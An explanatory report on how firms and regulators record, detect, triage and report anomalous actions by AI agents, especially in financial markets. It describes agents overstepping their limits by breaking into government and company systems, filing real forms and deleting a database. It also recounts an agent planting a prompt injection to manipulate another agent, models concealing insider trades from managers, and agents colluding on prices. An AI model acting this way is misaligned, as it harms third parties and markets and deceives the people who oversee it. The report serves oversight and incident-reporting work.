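# Reporting unusual actions by deployed AI agents to outside regulators

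## What reporting an AI agent to a regulator involves

An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and takes actions through tools or accounts, with a person approving few of the steps. Firms use agents to compare prices, buy goods, trade, move money and fill in forms. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the company that trains the underlying model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer is the firm or person that runs the agent for its own purposes, such as a broker or an asset manager. One company can be both. In most of the incidents that became public in 2026, the developer was also the deployer because it was running its own model in tests.

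An anomalous action is one outside an AI agent's mandate or usual pattern, whether or not it causes harm or breaks a law. Many such actions concern only the firm that runs the agent. Others affect people outside it, such as other traders, a supplier, or a government office that receives a form. Reporting means giving a public authority an account of the action that it can act on. Banks and brokers already report suspicious payments and orders to authorities. Reporting on AI agents is new, and most of the rules are still voluntary or narrow.

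### The five steps

The steps, in order, are to record, detect, triage, decide and report. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that a firm can allow a purchasing agent to compare offers without permitting it to place an order. As an example, suppose a manufacturer tells such an agent to price 400 steel brackets at three suppliers. The agent's login at each supplier's website also lets it place orders. One supplier shows the delivery charge only after the buyer confirms the order. The agent confirms the order, copies the full price into its table and moves on to the next supplier.

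The firm's systems record in real time the instruction, the pages the agent opened, each command it sent, the replies, the login it used and the times. Without that record, the firm would have only an invoice for 400 brackets and could not tell whether it came from an agent's action or a clerk's mistake.

Detection comes next. The firm has a rule that any order from a login meant for pricing triggers an alert, which is an automated signal that an action needs review. An alert is not yet a suspicion, because the order might be proper, for instance if a buyer in another department had approved it by phone.

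Triage is the internal review that closes an alert, escalates it or turns it into a report. If an agent has placed an unusual order for brackets, for example, a reviewer reads the record and checks whether anyone authorised the order, whether the supplier's page contained instructions to confirm it, and whether the agent has done the same thing elsewhere. Someone also cancels the order while the review is under way.

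The firm then decides whether to report. It checks what it now knows against the reporting triggers that apply to it, which are the facts or beliefs that make a report compulsory, and considers whether a voluntary report would be useful. In the brackets case, there is probably no authority to tell. The firm explains itself to the supplier, removes the agent's permission to place orders, and keeps the file.

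Suppose the same agent works for a broker, which lets it ask dealers for bond prices. To get a firm quote, the agent sends a large buy order and cancels it seconds later. Other traders may have seen demand that did not exist. The record, the alert and the review are much the same as they were for the brackets, but a market regulator has an interest in the outcome, so the last step is a report to that regulator. In it, the broker states what it told the agent to do, what the agent did, what then happened in the market, and what the broker does not yet know.

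### Who can report, and what they can see

The deployer is usually best placed to report, because it wrote the mandate and only it can be sure that an agent told to "compare" was not also allowed to "order". It also holds the logs of the systems in which the agent acted. It may lack the agent's own trail of outputs and tool calls, which stays with the vendor when the vendor hosts the agent. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, says that the laboratories can see what their agents wrote and which tools they called, but only the enterprise can see what those calls did. Mitiga has security services to sell, but this division of the evidence follows from where the logs are kept.

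A developer can review far more agent activity than any one customer can. OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. But a developer often will not know what a customer wanted its agent to do. An agent's order for brackets, for example, looks the same whether or not the customer had forbidden it.

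A trading venue, such as an exchange, sees orders, cancellations and prices from all its members at once. It can notice that an order moved the price, or that several firms' systems acted alike. It does not see what a portfolio manager told an agent to do, so it can report a suspicious pattern but rarely explain it.

People who see the effects of an agent's actions may not know that an agent caused them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave an agent full internet access for a hacking exercise, and the agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how a student, Sinan Can Demir, spotted the code and warned the project's maintainer. Two accounts run by the agent then argued with him. He did not realise that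 he was dealing with an AI, so he could have reported a malicious user but not an agent. The Australian government did not even detect the intrusion into its portal before OpenAI wrote to it. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them twelve days later.

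Employees of a deployer or developer can see things that outsiders can't, such as an alert that a manager closed too quickly or a decision to keep quiet. They may know only part of what happened, and they take a personal risk in reporting it.

No single party holds the whole account, so a complete report depends largely on whether the parties share what they know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its findings included a need for stronger contract terms on when vendors must notify customers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A deployer that wants the developer's share of the evidence would do well to agree on access to it before anything goes wrong.

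### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave one class of anomalous action the official name "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

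Under the definition set out in the National Law Review, an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The policies can be explicit or implicit, so the operator need not have foreseen and forbidden the exact action. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

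The bracket order easily fits most of this definition, and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of control incidents outside computer security. It is less clear whether the order was "significant". A cancelled order for a few hundred brackets may not be, while a bond order of many millions may be, and a firm has to set a threshold somewhere in between. Severity scoring, which the agencies recommend, is one way to set it. If the supplier's website had rejected the order because the account had no credit, the firm would have had a near-miss, provided that the order would have been significant if it had gone through.

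Under the definition, an event counts whether or not it affects anyone beyond the developer, as Hoefer (2026) stresses in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. His example is a model that Anthropic was testing and had told to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications over May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

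The older terms of computer security fit that case badly because no one hacked anything. A cybersecurity incident is one in which a system or its information is the target, while a control incident is one in which the AI system is the source. The two overlap when an agent breaks into someone else's computer. For example, the intrusion into the Australian portal was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for the agency that ran the portal, and each had its own reasons to report it.

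An "uninstructed" action is one that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent will read and the agent follows it as an instruction. If the supplier's page had contained hidden instructions to confirm the purchase, the agencies would treat the agent as instructed by an attacker. They treat a model with a deliberately built-in backdoor the same way. Instructed and uninstructed actions need different repairs. If an attacker wrote the instruction, the firm has to find the attacker and close the opening, but if nobody did, the fault lies in the agent or in the permissions the firm gave it.

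The distinction is of little use to whoever receives the unwanted order, which is why the TechRadar piece counts it as a blind spot in the guidance. It is also hard to apply early. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that ordinary network monitoring may not capture a prompt injection, and a model can behave differently when investigators rerun the same situation. A firm will often not know whether an action was "uninstructed" until triage is well advanced, so it makes little sense to build that test into the alert.

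AISI's agent shows how complicated the classification can get. It also hid its own prompt injection in a message on the developer's project page to manipulate the developer's coding agent. Nobody had told AISI's agent to do that. If the developer's agent had obeyed, its action would arguably have counted as instructed, with another AI agent as the adversarial source.

These terms come from voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, in particular unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices "may also apply" to deployers. NIST plans separate guidance on incidents with autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

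"Anomalous action" is the broader term. It covers both what an agent did under a prompt injection and behaviour that is merely unusual, such as a trading agent that stays within every limit but suddenly places ten times its normal number of orders.

### How long reports took in 2026

A report can arrive late because nobody noticed the event or because those who noticed it waited to report it. The dates of the best-known cases of 2026 help to tell the two apart. These cases include three not yet mentioned. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts how Gemini, Google's model, hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run.

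| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to affected party or authority | Publication | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September, by email | 24 September, by the prime minister; 28 September, by OpenAI | Information Age, from documents tabled in parliament; press reports and OpenAI for publication |
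| Anthropic model and the false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | Early October | October | TechRadar; Hoefer |
| Anthropic model and the State Department visa forms | May and August | No date given | Anthropic told the government; no date given | October | Hoefer |
| Gemini and three companies | May | No date given | No date given | About September, after a press enquiry | TechRadar; Fischer and Presta |
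| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI | OpenAI told the EU's AI Office; no date given | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 26 August, full report by OpenAI | OpenAI's technical report; Fortune; Fischer and Presta |
| AISI's test agent and an open-source project | 25–28 July | At the time, by a student | The student warned the maintainer at the time | 4 August, by AISI | SC Media |

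The Medicare case has the firmest dates. The agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to the statistics portal of another, Services Australia, and found a way to make the server carry out commands without a password. KBIA's account dates this to 18 July, which cannot be right because OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the events in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives 18 June. The documents tabled in parliament give the small hours of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* count from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, but the gap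 is 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

Of those 83 days, 54 passed before OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, and another 29 passed before the email. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the last 29 days, because the earlier delay was a failure of detection.

The delay continued after OpenAI sent the email. It went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, that afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. A regulator that wants reports about agents needs staff who check the inbox and a rule for whom they notify next.

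The email was also wrong on one point. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, and eight days later officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister, which described the incident as "low impact". Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that by the end of the month OpenAI said the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, though it still found no access to individual patient records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He is probably right, but early reports will contain errors like this one, so a reporting procedure has to get corrections to everyone who received the original claim.

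In Philadelphia, nearly all of the delay appears to have come before Anthropic detected the tip. Anthropic noticed the tip 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police department within days. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. These dates, like those for the visa forms, come from commentators' accounts, not from Anthropic's own statement.

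The Gemini dates are the least well supported. TechRadar says Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach in May, while Fischer and Presta write that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Both could be true if the two months are counted from when Google learned of the breach, but neither account gives that date or cites a statement by Google.

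The order was reversed in the Hugging Face case. The victim publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI then searched for similar events and found the Medicare breach.

A long gap between an intrusion and its disclosure leaves the affected organisation less time to save the evidence. According to the TechRadar piece, firms typically keep logs of this kind for 90 days. An organisation that hears of an intrusion after 83 days therefore has a week left to save them.

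### Tests and customer use

Every case in the table arose in training or testing. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model that entered the Medicare portal was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. AISI had deliberately switched off some of its agent's safeguards. It found 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Eurasia Review's article rightly warns against reading this as a failure rate for products on sale. The testers set the conditions to see what the agents could do at their most capable.

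The way the trouble started does carry over to customer use. In the Medicare and visa cases, an agent with a legitimate task met an obstacle, a refused request or a form that would not load, and found a way round it that nobody had approved. Agents in customer use meet obstacles all day. These cases cannot show how often such agents go round them with the usual safeguards on, and the rate may well be much lower. But a customer's agent often holds real credentials and spending power, so it may be able to act against its operator's wishes without breaking into anything.

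Few cases from customer use are public, but that is poor evidence that such cases are rare. Developers found several of their incidents by searching huge archives of test runs, and a typical deployer has made no such search. The TechRadar author counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, all from training or evaluation, and believes the true number is above 80. Records of what agents have done inside ordinary companies are in those companies' logs. The companies have had little reason to publish them, and hardly any law requires it. Fischer and Presta judge that not one of even the laboratories' breakouts has clearly met the threshold in US state laws. None of the six cases in the table involved a trade or a payment.

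## Which agent actions in markets are worth reporting

AI agents already trade in real markets, mostly for small investors or as parts of larger systems that people supervise. Like the test agents of 2026, a trading agent can overstep its instructions, but it can also do damage while staying within them.

### How far agents act in markets today

Professional firms were still cautious about using AI in trading in early 2026. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is an industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets, where banks, dealers and large investors trade with each other. According to FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), which draws on discussions with its members, firms mostly use AI inside one module of a larger trading system, for example to forecast a price. Controls outside the AI cap the size and price of each order, and human traders can step in. FMSB concluded that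 AI systems dealing with one another without human supervision were "not yet a reality".

FMSB's reassurance deserves some caution, because its members run these systems and it sees no clear need for separate AI rules. But the Dutch markets regulator, AFM, has no such stake and reached much the same view two months later. Its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes fully autonomous trading by agents as "not widespread" and typically subject to approvals that people designed.

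Staff of FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, asked member firms what they were doing with agents. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists six types that firms are beginning to explore: agents that converse with users, write software, detect fraud, watch for market abuse and money laundering, automate office processes, and execute trades. It gives no figures for how many firms use each. Only the last type exists to trade, but a surveillance agent that wrongly closes an alert could hide another agent's bad trade.

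Retail brokers have moved faster. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began to let customers connect an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate investment account. The agent could read balances and order history and trade shares on its own, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Others followed, and *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) looked at ten major brokers and platforms that offered such connections by August.

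Those connections needed some technical skill. At the end of September, Robinhood made that skill unnecessary by offering built-in agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a feature called Loops that lets customers tell an agent in plain English to check the market every morning or run a strategy overnight. Customers can require the agent to ask before each trade, but they don't have to.

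More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by then. Roberts also writes that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions per account per day if they all came from those accounts, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and balances as well as trades.

The September launch makes the FMSB and AFM findings out of date for retail trading, but not for wholesale markets. It shows how many people can now use an agent, but provides much less evidence of how many do. None of these accounts describes a customer's agent making an unauthorised trade.

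### Four classes of action

The simplest class is a breach of mandate. Suppose a customer asks an agent to warn her when any one share makes up more than a fifth of her portfolio, and when one does, the agent sells some of it. The price is fair and no other trader notices, so the matter is between her and her broker. But if the broker finds the same unrequested sale in 400 accounts, it has a faulty product that is moving customers' money, and the regulator has good reason to want to know.

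Breaches are easier to identify when the agent's mandate is specific. *AI, Cybersecurity And Digital Assets* (Anderson, 2026) distinguishes telling a system to buy a set quantity at a set price from telling it to develop and carry out a strategy as the news changes. Anyone can see when an agent has exceeded the first kind of instruction, but almost any trade arguably falls within the second. A firm that wants to catch breaches therefore has to add specific limits, such as which securities the agent may trade and how much it may lose in a day.

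The next class is a pattern that looks like market abuse. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to give a false impression of demand or supply. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices. AFM explains how an algorithm that learns by trial and error could arrive at either without anyone intending it. Suppose such an agent has to sell 50,000 shares and its score is the average price it gets. The best bid is €10.00. During training, it happens to place large buy orders just below that price. Other traders take them for real demand and bid €10.02. The agent then sells at the higher price and cancels its own buy orders. It has earned €1,000 more than it would have by selling at €10.00, so training makes it more likely to repeat this. FMSB calls this behaviour "conceptually possible" if nothing constrains the agent, but neither body reports a real case.

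Insider dealing, which is trading on price-sensitive information that is not public, is also worth reporting. An agent with access to a bank's email could read about an unannounced merger and buy shares in one of the companies.

Some troubling trading patterns fall outside this class. The AFM worries about algorithms that detect signs of a pension fund's large order and buy first, which raises the price the fund pays. The firm probably has no abuse to report if its agent used only public prices, but it probably does if the agent learned of the order from the firm's client book.

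A malfunction is an action that serves nobody's purpose, including the agent's. In one of FMSB's hypothetical cases, an agent treats a price movement as a signal without recognising that its own trades caused it. It buys, the price rises, and it buys more. The 2012 losses at Knight Capital, where faulty software sent millions of unwanted orders, show how expensive such a loop can be even without AI. A malfunction is worth reporting when its orders moved a price or interfered with other people's trading. If the firm's size limit blocked every order, the malfunction was a near-miss, and a report would be useful mainly as a warning to other firms with the same software.

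The hardest cases to report are joint effects of several agents, none of which looks odd alone. FMSB imagines two dealers, each with a learning agent that quotes prices for the bonds of mid-sized companies. Bad news arrives, both agents withdraw their quotes at the same moment, and the price drops sharply because sellers can't find a buyer. Each withdrawal looks like a sensible reaction to risk in that dealer's own log, and only the trading venue can see that both agents withdrew.

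Shared models could make this more common. Nine of the ten brokers and platforms in Adoni's count accept Claude, so many customers' agents may run on the same model and read the same news. But agents that share a model may still behave differently. In public contests Adoni describes, leading models traded with real money, and most traded too much and lost money. They made wildly different decisions even under the same instructions.

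A rule requiring firms to report odd behaviour will miss the joint effects of several firms' agents when no single agent has behaved oddly. A firm can still tell the regulator that its agent was active during a sudden price move and what the agent did. If several firms do so, the regulator can combine their reports to work out what happened.

### What experiments have found

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on insider dealing. The researchers made OpenAI's GPT-4 the trader at an invented investment firm. The model learned from messages that the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter, and its search for promising trades failed. Then a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger and mentioned that management disapproved of insider dealing.

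GPT-4 made the trade in about three quarters of the runs. When it reported the trade to its manager, it left out the tip in about 90% of those cases and gave some other reason, such as market trends. It usually denied knowing about the merger when asked directly. The rates were lower when the researchers removed some of the pressure or told the model more firmly not to break the law.

The researchers designed the scenario to elicit this behavior, so the three-quarters figure does not estimate how often a trading agent would do it in actual use. The experiment does show that an agent's explanation can be false, and that a reviewer who relies on it may close a case that should go to a regulator.

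Later work suggests that other models behave as GPT-4 did. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) reused the scenario with Meta's Llama 3.3 and got concealed insider trades from that model too. This was not an independent attempt at replication, because Hobbhahn was one of the researchers and the aim was to get examples of deception for testing a detector. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti and colleagues, 2024), from a group at the Bank of Italy, asked a range of models to play the head of a financial company who could use customers' money to pay the company's debts. The models differed greatly in how readily they took the money, and the expected profit and the risk of punishment both affected their decisions. A firm that replaces the model behind its agent therefore can't assume that the old test results still hold.

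Other experiments concern tacit collusion, in which sellers stop competing and prices stay high, though the sellers have no agreement and do not communicate. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. After each round, the agents saw the prices and their own sales and profits, and they could leave notes for themselves. The researchers told the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

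The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on the wording of their instructions. Agents reminded that lower prices usually bring more sales set lower prices than agents whose instructions stressed not undermining profitability. The second group often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. Neither wording would look suspicious to a compliance officer. But the simulated market had only two sellers and predictable customers, so the experiment doesn't show whether prices would stay above the competitive level with a dozen competitors or after a new one entered.

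*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines the same question in securities markets. Its traders are algorithms simpler than language models, and they learn by trial and error how much to trade. Each has some information about a share's true value. The more they buy, the closer the price rises to that value and the less profit is left, so they would all gain if they all held back.

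A simplified version with two traders shows how much they can gain by holding back. Suppose the share is worth *v* more than its current price, and each share bought raises the price by *λ*. A trader who buys *x*₁ shares while the other buys *x*₂ earns *x*₁(*v* − *λx*₁ − *λx*₂). If each maximizes its own profit given what the other buys, both buy *v*/3*λ* and earn *v*²/9*λ*. If both buy only *v*/4*λ*, each earns *v*²/8*λ*, which is 12.5% more. Either could earn still more by buying more while the other holds back, and that normally keeps them competing.

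In the simulations the algorithms learned to hold back anyway, in two ways. When prices carried little random noise, an algorithm could treat an unusual price as a sign that the other had traded too much, and it responded with a spell of aggressive trading. The threat of this response kept both from trading too much. When there was a lot of noise, no such threat was possible, but the algorithms still became timid. An aggressive trade would sometimes lose money by bad luck, and the algorithm would then abandon it for good. Every algorithm that learned this way ended up with the same bias, which the paper calls "artificial stupidity". This matters for reporting because a reviewer who looks for signals or threats between agents would find none.

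More recent tests have put language models in fuller simulated markets. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave models different instructions and had them trade in a simulated share market with a working order book. The models followed the strategies in their instructions, and he warns that similar instructions could make many agents trade alike. In early 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, had several models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, wrote to its competitors and proposed an open cartel in which they would all charge the same prices. Unlike tacit collusion, this leaves messages that a reviewer can find. No real customer paid those prices, and few firms would give an agent that instruction, but a retail customer might plausibly type something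 similar into a trading app.

### What happened in real markets

The clearest joint effect on record came from trading programs that were not AI agents in the present sense. On 6 May 2010 a US fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that high-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly began trading them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

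In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fall spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market stopped the slide, during which every program had followed its rules.

That account turned out to be incomplete. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. The regulators' 2010 report does not mention him, and economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed. So what looks like a joint effect can include abuse by one trader, and even regulators with the full order data may take years to find it. We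 can't tell from the crash how agents that learn or read the news would have behaved, and exchanges have since added more automatic pauses.

Researchers have found something closer to tacit collusion at German petrol stations, which began to use pricing algorithms widely in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2020) used price data for stations across the country. There was no list of which stations had bought the software, so the paper inferred this from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. It then compared margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price.

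Margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted an algorithm and had competitors nearby. There was no such rise at stations with a local monopoly, which suggests that the software worked by weakening competition. In places with just two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted an algorithm. If both did, margins rose by about 28%, and the increase began only about a year after the second adoption. One would expect this delay if the algorithms took time to learn not to undercut each other.

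This evidence that tacit collusion can raise the prices ordinary customers pay is better than any simulation's, but it is still indirect. The researchers could not inspect the software, so they could not tell whether the algorithms learned to keep prices up or the vendor designed them to. Petrol stations also post prices in public and face the same few rivals every day, which makes coordination easier than in most securities markets.

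AFM describes a more recent case in the stock market. In April 2025 an account on X with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, and the gain disappeared when the White House denied the story. AFM attributes the speed to trading models that read social media. Those models may well have contributed, but news organisations repeated the claim and people traded on it too. Index prices alone can't show how much of the swing came from models and how much from people, and hardly anyone outside the trading firms could say which orders came from a model.

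### The problem of intent

A trader who places a large order and cancels it a second later may be spoofing or may have changed his mind. The law often distinguishes the two by the trader's intent. When an agent places and cancels the same orders without being told to, there may be no human intent behind them.

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also prohibits orders that fix a price at an artificial level. Neither test depends on intent. The agent that sold 50,000 shares at €10.02 misled other traders about demand, which probably breaches Article 12. The firm could defend itself by proving that it had a legitimate reason for the orders and that they conformed with an accepted market practice. That would be hard to prove for buy orders that served only to raise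 a selling price. The AFM considers firms fully accountable for what their self-learning models do.

Intent matters again when a case is serious enough for a criminal court, because the EU directive on criminal penalties for market abuse covers intentional conduct. Insider dealing also raises a question about knowledge, because MAR prohibits a person who possesses inside information from using it to trade. In the *Spector Photo Group* case of 2009, the EU's Court of Justice held, under an earlier law, that someone who trades while holding inside information is presumed to have used it unless they can show otherwise. A bank whose agent found the merger news in the bank's own email would struggle to rebut that presumption. The bank could argue that no human there had read the message, but it is uncertain how a court would treat this argument.

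US law depends much more on state of mind, which lawyers call *scienter*. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the main securities anti-fraud rule requires an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Lower courts also accept serious recklessness. For futures, Congress defined spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", and the CFTC has said that recklessness does not meet that test.

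Prosecutors have proved intent behind an algorithm before. At the 2015 trial of Michael Coscia, a futures trader convicted of spoofing, the programmer who wrote his software testified about what Coscia had asked it to do. With a learning agent, there may be no such request. For example, the customer asked for a good price, the broker supplied the account, and the developer trained a general model. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asks whether anything can substitute for scienter (intent or knowledge of wrongdoing) when no person is behind a financial crime.

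Regulators have partial substitutes for a manipulation case. US brokers must supervise their business and control the orders they send to market, and a regulator can enforce this duty without proving that anyone meant to manipulate a price. Some securities fraud provisions require only negligence. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, says "The AI did it" is no defence to inadequate surveillance. But a penalty for poor supervision treats the event as a lapse in controls, and it may not reach a retail customer who has no duty to supervise.

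Robinhood says that its customers are solely responsible for what their agents do. According to Roberts, it compares an agent's suggestions and actions to help from the internet or a friend. A customer might tell an agent to look for opportunities overnight and wake up to find that it placed and cancelled a hundred large orders. In the EU, the orders could count as manipulation whatever she intended. In the US, it would be hard to show that she intended to spoof, and just as hard to show that Robinhood or the developer did.

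Once a firm has reviewed such a pattern and let the agent carry on, it can no longer say that the behaviour was a surprise. In the US, the decision to let the agent continue could itself be evidence of recklessness or even intent. This also closes a loophole in which a firm gives its agent a profit target, deliberately avoids checking how the agent meets it, and keeps the money.

Tacit collusion is a gap in EU and US competition law, which generally requires an agreement or some contact between the sellers. Two algorithms that independently learn not to undercut each other may break no rule, even though customers pay more. Regulators will hear about this from firms only if firms can report worrying behaviour without first deciding that it is illegal.

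A firm shouldn't wait to establish intent before reporting a suspicious trading pattern. EU rules require many firms to report suspected abuse, and the orders themselves can justify the suspicion. The operator's instructions to the agent are still important evidence, especially in the US, but they may take weeks to establish. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did. A broker that can make this comparison can send the regulator the orders and cancellations first, then add the instructions once it has checked them.

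## Recording what an agent did and tracing who runs it

A broker can give a regulator an agent's instructions only if someone kept them. Financial firms have long had to keep records of their orders and trades, but few laws require anyone to record what a trading agent read, wrote or tried to do before it placed an order. Investigators can't recover most of that afterwards.

### What the record has to hold

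Suppose an asset manager tells an agent to buy 20,000 shares in a company, but the agent sends the order four times and buys 80,000. To find out why, the firm needs a record of the exact instruction, the system prompt (the standing text the agent receives with every task), and everything the agent then read, such as prices, news and the broker's replies. The record should also include the reasoning trace (the text the model wrote while working out what to do), every tool call (a command the agent sent to another system), the orders themselves, and the name of anyone who approved them.

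Blocked actions also belong in the record. In practices published in October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA asked firms to preserve rejected tool calls as far as an investigation needs them, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If the asset manager's own size limit stopped a fifth order, the exchange never received it, so only the firm's log can show that the agent was still trying to buy.

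Each log entry needs a reliable timestamp. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* warns that a fully connected log can be useless in an incident if its timestamps are unreliable or it lacks key details. US brokers must keep the clocks they use for order records within 50 milliseconds of official time, but no such rule covers a log of an agent's reasoning. If that log's clock is two seconds behind, the firm may not be able to tell whether the agent sent its second order before or after the first confirmation arrived.

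The agent must also be unable to alter or delete the record. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports the chief executive's explanation that the agent had blanket permission to run such commands. The agent would also have deleted any log stored in that database. The incident is one of the few public cases from ordinary business use.

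The TechRadar piece recommends relying on the logs of the systems that receive an agent's commands, and treating the agent's account of itself as a claim. A firm can also use a hash chain to make tampering detectable. For each entry *e*ᵢ, software computes a short fingerprint *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ) from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so a reviewer can detect the change by comparing the latest fingerprint with a copy held on a separate system. A hash chain can't reveal actions that were never logged, so the software that carries out the agent's commands should write the log without the agent's involvement.

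### Which records explain the cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) identify which records an investigator needs for each possible cause of an incident. They borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes. They sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three kinds.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one task to the next. They include its training data, the feedback it received in training, the training method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text and commands between the model, the user and the tools. In the example, the scaffolding might have cut long replies short, so the broker's confirmation never reached the model. An investigator would look for this in the scaffolding's logs and in recent changes to its code.

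Contextual factors are features of the particular task and its surroundings, such as a vague instruction, a failing tool, or text planted by an attacker. Perhaps the broker's system accepted the order but returned an error message. To check this, the investigator needs the user's instruction, the material the agent read, and details of the tool: its version, what it let the agent do, its state before and after, and any errors.

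Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent noticed its inputs, understood them, chose an action or carried it out. For example, the agent might have received the confirmation intact but misread "accepted" as "waiting". The evidence for such an error is the agent's reasoning trace, outputs and actions. Ezell and his co-authors use "cognitive" for observable flaws, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

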